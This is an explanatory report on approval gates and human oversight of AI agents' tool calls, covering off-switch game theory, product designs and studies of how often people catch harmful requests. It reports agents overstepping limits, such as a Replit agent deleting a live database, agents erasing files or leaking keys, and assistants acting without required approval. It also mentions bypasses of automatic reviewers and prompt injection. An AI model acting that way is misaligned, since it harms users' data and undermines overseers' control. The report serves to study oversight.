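A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average after replacing every negative value with zero. This is never lower than E[U], the value of acting, because replacing negative numbers with zero can't lower an average. It is also never lower than 0, the value of stopping. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good.

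Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she says no, the result is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

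The gain of 8 is p·H from the break-even formula, since the booking is bad 40% of the time (p = 0.4) and a bad booking loses 20 on average (H = 20). The off-switch game is the same calculation with a person who makes no mistakes and takes no time or effort to answer, so d is 1 and c and f are 0.

### What happens when asking costs something or the answer is wrong

Asking can be only slightly better than acting at once, as Neth's other version of the example shows. There, the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that Alice will like it. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant should book without asking if the question would cause Alice more than half a point of annoyance or delay.

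Mistakes have a similar effect. A more reliable agent needs a more reliable approver if asking is to be better than acting at once. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer, or the assistant mishears her, with the same probability whether the booking is good or bad. In the uncertain case, asking remains better until the error rate reaches about 31%. In the confident case, an error rate of just over 1.2% makes asking worse, because nearly all the errors cancel bookings she would have enjoyed.

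Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss human error themselves. If the human's answer has nothing to do with U, waiting can't beat the better of acting and stopping. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. For less extreme cases, they assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and find that the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

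σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's answers follow the value of the action closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

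In the model, the human mostly errs when little is at stake and hardly ever allows a disaster. That assumption is optimistic for approval gates. A person who has stopped reading requests will approve disastrous ones as readily as trivial ones, so π hardly rises and the first term almost disappears.

Asking also has to be free. The off-switch result resembles a general theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under that theorem, more information never makes a decision worse on average, provided that the information is free and the decision-maker is certain to use it correctly. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Freedman and Gleave showed in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that free feedback is necessary for the off-switch game's main results. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework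 that the game comes from.

### A rational person who lacks a fact

Garber and colleagues also show that waiting can be wrong even if the delay does no harm and the person reasons without error. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

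| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user's best policy is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an average score of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is better because the user no longer blocks old code on version 1.0, where it works, and old code does little damage at worst.

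Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. If the assistant's request states which kind of code it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations, and asking every time is worth 2. A request that includes this fact is therefore better than a sensible mixture of asking and acting, which is better than a bare request for approval.

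### When the request itself is a warning

In an agent's ordinary work, asking has a downside, and the agent often knows more than the person about what it is going to do. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) added the downside of asking. At each step in its model, the agent acts or asks while the human trusts or oversees it, and the human can change the action only if the agent has asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) then added the human's private knowledge of how much she values each outcome and the agent's private knowledge of whether its proposal is sound.

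Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. If the shelf's bracket is sound, this is worth 430 to the operator. If the bracket is damaged, the stack will probably fall, and the expected value is −840. The robot's sensors can detect the damage, but the operator can't see it from the floor and thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is damaged. Each request subtracts 100 from the payoff, and overseeing subtracts nothing more.

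Suppose the operator treats requests as routine. She calculates that the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, so she approves it. She would refuse only if she thought the chance of damage was above about 34%. The robot has found a damaged bracket, but it expects her to approve anyway and asking would waste 100, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

Now suppose that both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage. The same request now tells her that the bracket is broken, and she stops the grab. The robot isn't sure how much she minds a fallen stack, and thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would refuse. Asking pays if that chance is greater than

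cost of asking ÷ (harm − cost of overseeing) = 100 ÷ 840 ≈ 0.12

so the robot should ask. The 30% doesn't appear in this threshold, because an operator who knows that the bracket is broken no longer needs to guess. Compared with never asking, the arrangement gains 96 per grab on average.

This is a reason, apart from fatigue, to keep requests rare. If the robot asked before every grab, the operator would learn nothing from being asked and would go back to approving on the basis of her 30%. Tong describes the same problem for a coding agent supervised by a chief executive who can't read the code. The agent has found a hidden bug that its proposed change would expose.

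Over repeated rounds, an operator who ignores requests may still learn to distrust the robot by watching loads fall. But if an action can't be undone, the operator learns this only after the harm has happened.

Tong's robot may be more cooperative than a real agent, since it has the same goal as the operator and can tell when its proposal is dangerous. It also has fewer options, because it can only act or ask, whereas a real agent that detected a broken bracket could pick another shelf. The agent in the risky-step case can't warn the developer, because it has mistaken the live database for a test server. A rule in the surrounding program has to stop it, and that rule will send the same request whether the restore is a mistake or what the developer wants. Unless the request states that the address belongs to the live database, the developer has to rely on her general impression of the agent,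 as the warehouse operator relied on her 30%. That impression will usually favour approval.

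## How does approval work in today's agents, and how does it differ from approving a failover?

Most widely used AI agents can hold a tool call until a person approves it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found an approval gate in 15 of them. Approving an agent's tool call differs from approving a failover because the requests arrive far more often, nobody has rehearsed the action, and the reason given for it usually comes from the agent that proposed it.

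### One tool call, from proposal to result

Suppose again that the online shop's agent has concluded that the database is corrupt. Its language model produces a tool call that names the restore tool, the midnight backup and the address of the database to overwrite. The program around the model checks this call against a set of rules before running it.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the order of the checks. Deny rules come first and block an action even if another rule allows it. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through without asking a person. Anything that neither set covers goes to a person. The shop might deny every command that deletes a backup and allow every command that only reads a log. The restore matches neither rule, so the program holds it. Because the deny rules come first, a broad allow rule such as "any command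 on this server" can't accidentally let through a command that deletes a backup. Sending unmatched actions to a person means that someone reviews the commands nobody thought of when writing the rules.

The program then saves the conversation and the pending tool call, and stops. A language model does no work between calls to it, so nothing has to keep running while the person decides, and the pause can last a minute or a week. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how the company's operations agent resumes. The approval request includes identifiers for the request, the paused run and the tool call. The answer returns them with "APPROVED" or "REJECTED", so the service can match the decision to the right call.

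Some tools also let the person edit the call. If a developer notices that the restore has the live database's address, she can replace it with the test server's and let the restore go ahead. If the person approves the call, the program makes it and passes the result to the model. If the person rejects it, the program passes the refusal to the model, which continues the task with another step. That step may be a safer repair, a question or much the same command in different words.

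The command that runs must be exactly the one the person saw, because otherwise they have approved something else. Even an unchanged command can go wrong if the situation has changed since the agent last looked. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short delay is enough for this to happen with agents that operate a computer through its screen.

The products that Wang and colleagues reviewed most often offered "allow" or "deny" plus a way to make the answer permanent, such as "always allow". AWS's documentation gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example buttons. Someone who chooses "always allow" for the restore tool also approves next month's restore without seeing it. Similarly, the person in Gagné's case may have acknowledged one database recovery too early and so removed the barrier to the next.

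These permissions also accumulate. Wang and colleagues found only two products with any way to narrow an agent's permissions again. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). One of them, Claude Cowork, offered no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder once granted. A new session started without the permission, but the old one kept it and stayed in the app's history.

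### What an approval request contains

Most of the 15 products with a gate request approval for one command or call at a time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells the coding agent Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code. That one instruction can lead to dozens of requests, one for each file change, command and call to an outside service. Devin, another coding agent, instead requests approval for its plan before starting and for the finished changes at the end. Other products accept one approval for a whole session.

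Products also differ in what triggers an approval request. Some request approval for every action, while others check the text of a command for dangerous patterns or estimate its risk. Microsoft's Agent Framework can request approval when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can work freely, and requests approval only when a command needs access outside it. According to Anthropic, letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut the number of requests in Claude Code by 84%.

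In the risky-step case, it matters what triggers an approval request. A list of dangerous patterns might catch the mistaken restore, but it would also catch every legitimate restore to the real test server, and after twenty of those the developer would have little reason to read the next request closely. A sandbox that includes the test server and excludes the live database works much better if someone has set the boundary correctly, because it would produce a request only for the mistake.

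An approval request may consist only of the question "Allow this action?" More often it shows the raw command on a single line. Some products also explain the risk, and some show a diff for file changes, which is a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions. Wang and colleagues observe that the most informative displays (diffs for file changes and summaries for whole plans) accompany the least common kinds of request. Ordinary commands make up most requests and come with the least information.

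A raw command can be complete and accurate but still omit what the approver needs to know. The request might show the developer a restore from last night's backup to the machine at 10.0.4.17, and she would have no reason to refuse unless she remembered that this machine is the live database. Someone who doesn't read commands at all can only guess whether to approve.

Wang and colleagues reviewed products as they were in April 2026 and wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic has since made an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code, so many requests there no longer reach a person.

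### A gate in software and an instruction in the prompt

A much simpler way to make an agent ask first is to tell it to. A user can write "check with me before you delete anything" in the prompt, or in a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session. When the agent follows the instruction, it stops and asks, so the result looks the same as a gate.

A gate still holds the call when the model doesn't follow its instructions, because the gate is software outside the model. An instruction works only if the model recognises that an action falls under it and produces a question instead of a tool call. If the model produces the tool call, the tool runs. Wang and colleagues compare this to "asking the agent to promise to behave". The model interpreting the rule may also have been misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or file so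 that the model treats it as an instruction.

An instruction to ask before overwriting live data can also fail without an attacker. It wouldn't help in the risky-step case, where the model mistakes the live database for a test server. A gate that compares the address with a list of live machines would still hold the call.

In the review, people without programming skills mostly wrote their rules in everyday language and relied on the model to follow them. Developers wrote rules that software could enforce, which is a stronger safeguard. Enforced approval is therefore least likely for the people who have the most trouble telling whether a command is dangerous.

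In July 2025, with neither a gate nor a boundary to stop it, an agent from Replit, a company whose product lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. This is very close to the risky-step case. They also use it to illustrate permissions that widen over time, though a configuration that was too broad from the start would have been just as dangerous.

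If their diagnosis is right, a better instruction would have left the dangerous access in place. A software gate on production changes would have held the deletion for approval, but a person would still have had to notice what it was. It would have been more reliable to give the agent credentials that didn't work on the live database. Development tasks rarely need to write to live data, so this would hardly have hindered the work, and it wouldn't have depended on anyone's attention.

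Users sometimes believe an agent will ask for approval when it won't. The Claude chatbot that Michael and Roesner tested had three settings for each tool, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. The technical record in their browser marked the call as not requiring approval, which shows that the software let it through, and Michael and Roesner conclude that an automatic reviewer made the decision. When they asked the model why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request, but a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. An unsent draft harms nobody, and many people would be glad not to be asked about one, but Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this behaviour off other than blocking the tool.

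ChatGPT had a different gap. In ordinary chat mode, it asked before every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, where the model controls a browser on a remote computer, Michael and Roesner found no permission settings, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode required permission for the same access. Requiring approval for an action does little good if the agent can take the same action another way without approval.

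### Six differences from a failover

The comparison below is between a cross-region failover and an ordinary tool call by a coding or office agent.

| | Regional failover | Agent's tool call |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a decision arise? | Perhaps once a year | Up to dozens of times in one task |
| Has anyone rehearsed the action? | Often, in drills | Rarely, since the agent composes it on the spot |
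| Is there evidence that doesn't come from the proposer? | Yes, from alarms, dashboards and colleagues | Often only the agent's own account |
| Does waiting do harm? | Yes, because customers have no service | Usually it only delays the work |
| Is the possible loss bounded? | Largely, to recent data and the time needed for repairs | Only by what the agent has permission to do |
| Does the approver know the system? | Usually, as an on-call engineer | Sometimes |

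The clearest difference in the approval gate's favour is that holding a tool call usually delays only the agent's own task. This keeps the cost of each request in the break-even formula low.

The size of the possible loss is another reason to require approval for an agent's actions, since a refusal can prevent more damage when the action could destroy more. A regional failover may lose the latest records and, as at GitHub in 2018, take a day to fix, but engineers know roughly what they are risking. A tool call can do whatever the agent's credentials permit, which might include emailing every customer or deleting the backups along with the database. But people can't weigh a loss they can't foresee, so the wide range of possible losses is at least as good a reason to reduce the agent's permissions.

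Engineers can write and practise a failover plan beforehand, whereas an agent writes a new command for each situation. New commands are more likely to be wrong, so the person approving them has more mistakes to catch. They are also harder to judge. An engineer who has run the same plan twelve times will probably notice a step that looks different, but has no familiar version to compare with a new command.

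Approval is less reliable when requests are frequent. Somebody who makes one such decision a year can give it their full attention, but judging by the figures from Anthropic's testers, catch rates are much lower after a long run of requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, also found that most of them considered supervision demanding even when the agent had reduced their workload.

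The shortage of independent evidence is perhaps the most serious difference, because it is easy to overlook. An engineer who doubts a failover request can open a dashboard or call a colleague in the data centre. The request the developer receives may come with a clear explanation that the agent is loading last night's backup onto the test server. That explanation repeats a mistake the agent hasn't noticed, so nothing in it will sound wrong, and she would have to open the settings file to find out. Software can supply some of the missing evidence by independently working out which machine an address belongs to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents preview which files or resources an action will touch, and such a preview is most useful if the model doesn't write it.

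Approvers vary widely in how well they know the system they are asked about. A developer working on her own program may know it better than an on-call engineer knows any one of a hundred databases. Someone using an office assistant may never have seen the system that a tool call would change.

Refusing a tool call can therefore be worth more than refusing a failover, because waiting does little harm and the possible losses are large. But frequent requests, missing evidence and unfamiliar systems make a person less likely to refuse at the right moment, so an approval gate on tool calls can prevent less harm than one on failovers, even when there is more harm to prevent.

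### Agents that repair live systems

Operations agents, which investigate outages and propose repairs, are much closer to failover with manual approval. Microsoft sells one called Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services running). AWS launched its own as AWS DevOps Agent and now calls it AWS Ops Agent.

Approving an agent's action and approving a failover both follow the stages of detecting, proposing, deciding and executing. In AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, an alarm or a ticket starts an investigation automatically, and the agent works through measurements, logs and recent code changes until it has a probable cause and a plan to fix it. The main difference from a failover is that the agent writes the plan at that point, so nobody has tested it. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* presents writing the plan during the incident as an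 advantage, since the same symptom may call for a restart in one case and more computing capacity in another.

On the other points, approval works better for an operations agent than for a coding agent. The approver is usually an engineer who knows the service. Alarms and dashboards exist independently of the agent, so the engineer can check its diagnosis. A single team has far fewer outages than a coding agent has tool calls. But waiting for approval does harm, as it does whenever the proposed action is a remedy.

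### How Azure SRE Agent asks

Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a repair and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it makes the repair and reports afterwards. In Microsoft's sample request, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory usage, proposes restarting it, and warns that this may interrupt the service for 30 to 60 seconds. The request has buttons to approve or deny it, and only users with an administrator role can approve. The agent runs commands that only read information without requesting approval.

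The buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure. When the agent sends an email or posts a message in Microsoft Teams, it relies on its own reasoning and the customer's written instructions, even in Review mode. Customers who want stricter control over those actions have to add a software check themselves. Whether the product enforces approval therefore doesn't depend on whether an action can be undone. It enforces approval for a restart that is over in a minute, but not for an email that wrongly tells customers about a data loss and can't be unsent.

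Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents but lists Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan. If a customer keeps that default, the agent makes repairs automatically when it has the necessary permissions. If it lacks them, it requests temporary access from a person, even in Autonomous mode. Granting that access isn't quite the same as deciding whether the repair is a good idea.

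Microsoft suggests that new customers spend two to four weeks in Review mode, then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of repair they consistently approve. This resembles Zaitsev's advice to automate only after the software has built up a good record, but a particular kind of outage may not occur even once in four weeks. Microsoft also bases the switch on whether people approved the repairs, not on whether the repairs worked.

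Microsoft's sample request is a doubtful use of approval. If the engineer takes 15 minutes to answer, as in Zaitsev's calculation, the application stays slow for 15 minutes to avoid, at worst, a needless one-minute interruption. Waiting would be a poor choice even if half of the agent's restarts were mistakes. It makes sense only if a restart can do more damage than the request mentions, such as losing work that customers haven't saved.

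### How the AWS agent limits what an approval can do

The AWS agent could originally only read information and recommend repairs. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, the company added "directed actions", operations that the agent carries out at an engineer's request. The agent has to show the exact operation, the resource it will change and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that nothing runs until someone approves.

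Approval is necessary here, but it isn't enough. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) describes the other limits, quoting the AWS user guide. The customer gives the agent a role that limits what it can do in an account. AWS also restricts the agent to a list of supported operations. After each approval, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation on the approved resources.

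Even with an engineer's approval, the agent won't delete servers, storage or databases, or change the boundaries on its own permissions. AWS expects people to make deletions themselves with their own credentials. An inattentive approver therefore can't let the agent delete a whole database, as they could in a system where approval allows any action.

Takayama tested the agent on two staged faults. In one, he removed a firewall rule so that an application could no longer connect to its database. The agent's plan included the command to put the rule back. The software blocked this simple, correct repair because the command wasn't on the supported list, which protects customers from harmful repairs. In the other, a network route was missing. He asked the agent to carry out its plan and approved the request that followed. The agent added the route, and the application recovered.

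Here a person both requests the repair and approves the operation. In the older terms, this is a switchover with a confirmation step. On 2 December 2026 AWS documented how to run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it, or roll back changes. This makes it more like the staged recovery plans in AWS's Region switch service.

Another, slower route gives the approver more to examine. In an AWS walkthrough, a coding agent writes the proposed repair as a change to the files that define the system and submits it as a pull request, the standard way for programmers to offer a change for review. The change goes live after a developer approves it. The developer sees the lines that would change instead of a single command, but an outage may not leave time for a pull request.

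### Measured results

Both companies report large time savings. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously inside Microsoft in nine months, or roughly 130 a day. For Azure App Service, the time to bring an incident under control fell from an average of 40.5 hours, when people did all the work, to 3 minutes. AWS reports that customers and partners who tried its agent before general release cut their time to resolution by up to 75%, and that the agent identified the right cause in 94% of cases. One AWS customer's resolution time fell from 9.07 hours to 3.25.

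None of these figures compares repairs that waited for approval with repairs that didn't, so they can't show whether requiring approval helps. The AWS agent couldn't change anything during its trial period, so people still made every repair, and the savings must have come mostly from faster investigation. As agents get faster at everything else, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the outage. A 15-minute wait adds about 8% to a 3.25-hour incident, but it extends a 3-minute outage to 18 minutes.

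If 6% of diagnoses are wrong and each leads to a bad repair that takes two hours to undo, acting at once adds an average of about 7 minutes per incident, which is less than a 15-minute wait for approval. This estimate is rough because the 94% accuracy figure was reported by early users of a new product, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to anything from a harmless restart to the loss of a database. It is little guide to any particular repair, but it suggests that requiring approval for every repair would often lengthen outages.

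A demonstration that Microsoft published in 2026 contains a better case for asking a person for approval. An application could not reach its database because the database server had stopped accepting connections from the public internet. The agent found the cause, turned public access back on and added a firewall rule, and people contributed "just approval clicks". That was the right repair for a staged fault, but in a real company the security team might have closed that access on purpose an hour earlier, after discovering that someone was stealing data through it. The alarm, the diagnosis and the approval request could all look the same. An engineer who had heard from the security team would refuse the request, but one who approved it without checking would only delay the mistake by a few minutes.

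## How often do people catch a harmful request?

In an experiment published in August 2026, more than a thousand paid testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. In a smaller experiment published the same month, people from outside the software industry refused about six unwanted actions in ten. An approval gate would stop more than four times as many harmful actions if the second rate, rather than the first, is closer to what happens in practice, so the difference needs explaining.

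### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic ran the larger experiment to compare manual approval in Claude Code with the product's automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, so their own code was never at risk. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

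The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had acted as a second check after the automatic reviewer, they would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, but they refused six. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

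Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the experimenters chose when to show it. The comparison is fair if they chose at random, but if the timing depended on how far a tester had got, the later group may contain more people who were clicking quickly from the start.

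### How far does 13.6% carry over to real work?

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. Whether the testers behaved as people do at work is much less certain.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have approved a harmful command because it would only wipe a machine that existed for the study. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the testers were probably more careful than usual. A clearly dangerous command should also be easier to catch than a plausible one, such as the mistaken restore in the risky-step case, which looks just like the task the developer gave the agent.

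It's also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but developers in a chart caption. The article also doesn't include the share of harmless commands they refused. If they refused harmless commands at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, they weren't telling the two apart.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made the automatic reviewer the default. Customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop for approval, so the company gains if they accept the change. But manual approval had been Anthropic's own default until then, and the company was admitting that this default stopped only about one clearly dangerous command in seven. The direction of the result is easy to believe, though its exact size shouldn't be assumed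 to hold for people in general.

The automatic reviewer's 89% needs similar caution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted during employees' real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Commands designed for an experiment may leave less doubt about what the user has agreed to. Attackers can also make dangerous actions harder to catch. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it gets past the reviewer 80% of the time.

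In March, Anthropic wrote that switching from careful manual approval to the automatic reviewer was "arguably a regression", and in August it still advised customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people reviewing production changes are much more careful than the average tester. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't include anyone reviewing a production change.

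### A smaller experiment with a much higher catch rate

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

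One group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions. They refused the seven that went too far 59.6% of the time. Most of the variation came from a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Few people would mind that call, and without it the refusal rate rises to about 68%. The group did much better than Anthropic's testers, even though each person spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds on each.

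Nothing was at stake in this study either. The lack of consequences therefore can't be the whole reason for the 13.6%. Several other differences might explain the gap:

- Seven of Yan's 18 requests were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.
- Yan's participants read plain descriptions of familiar actions, whereas the testers had to recognise danger in a command.
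- Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes in total, which left little time for attention to fade.

Neither experiment varied these features separately, so the size of each effect is unknown. The two experiments also counted different things as failures. One counted approving $12 of travel insurance that nobody had asked the assistant to buy, though a participant may have wanted it. The other counted approving a clearly dangerous command, which is harder to defend.

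In a second group, 44 people saw only ten requests, because a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions. All seven unwanted actions remained, making up 70% of the requests instead of 39%. People refused 53.9% of these unwanted actions, no better than the first group. Filtering out safe requests saved time but didn't make people better at judging the rest, at least in such a short session.

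The remaining 35 people set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 unwanted actions. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than the first group, though the assignment wasn't fully random because Yan recruited some extra participants for this group alone.

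The first group caught more harmful requests but also wrongly refused about 6% of the necessary actions. Suppose again that one request in a thousand is harmful, each request costs 50 cents to review and each wrong refusal costs $50. By the break-even formula, approval by this group saves money only if a harmful action costs more than about $5,800, compared with $7,349 for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of good ones. The first group catches more than four times as much harm, but its threshold is only about a fifth lower because the extra wrong refusals offset most of the benefit.

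### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. The share they refuse fell from 7% to 3%, although the product, its models and its users all changed during that time.

People who approve 97% of requests could be catching every harmful one or none. Anthropic suggests that they are often clicking by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who refused only harmful requests would approve 99.9% of all requests. Users who refuse 3% are refusing 30 in a thousand, so at least 29 of those refusals must be of harmless requests. People may refuse a harmless command because they prefer another method or have changed their minds.

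Consequential requests seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most irreversible actions are what the user wants, so the harmful share should be smaller. A Claude model made these judgments, and it couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

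A comparison within Claude Code is more informative. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single requests. Part of the gap must come from what people are judging. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting the plan is a normal way to improve it. A request to run the program's tests leaves little to object to. People may also read plans more closely, but these figures don't prove that they would catch a harmful step in one.

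### How many people switch the prompts off

The approval rate covers only the prompts people still see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. The second rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

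About 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, and a person catches 13.6% of those that produce a prompt, approval stops at most about 10% of all harmful actions. The bypass sessions may contain more harm, because people let agents run longer in them, or less, because some run on machines where little can go wrong.

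People who only write a narrow rule to allow a harmless command are using approval sensibly, because they answer the question once and keep their attention for other requests.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, where users did have something to lose. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

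Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic started with flagged sessions, so these percentages aren't the chance of harm in an ordinary session. The way sessions were selected could also explain the difference between the two modes. Suppose customers run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and serious unrequested harm occurs in 12 sessions in each. If the safety systems flag 190 manual sessions and 500 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

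The users weren't comparable either. The automatic reviewer was still optional in May and June, so the people using it had chosen it and may have had different habits or different work. A session with manual approval could also include harmful commands that nobody saw because one of the user's own rules had allowed them, and in those cases the rule was at fault. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the automatic reviewer, it will undercount the harm in the automatic sessions.

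The method that did better in the experiment also did better in real projects. But the two groups could differ in so many ways that this result is weak evidence of how much better the method is.

### When nobody reads the request

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. Zhong and colleagues left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

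In reports that made the outcome clear, 40% of the harm could not be fully undone. Some agents erased personal documents that had no backup, and others leaked passwords or keys. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is shorthand for that directory on many systems.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without individual approval. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. A few reports involved both problems. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a person can read the request and still learn very little about what it will do.

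The reports that Zhong and colleagues studied can't be used to estimate how often people catch a harmful request, because someone who refuses a harmful command rarely writes about it publicly, and so the successes of manual approval are mostly missing. Dramatic losses are also more likely to be posted online than small ones. Zhong and colleagues analysed 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. The resulting counts are good evidence of how approval fails when it does.

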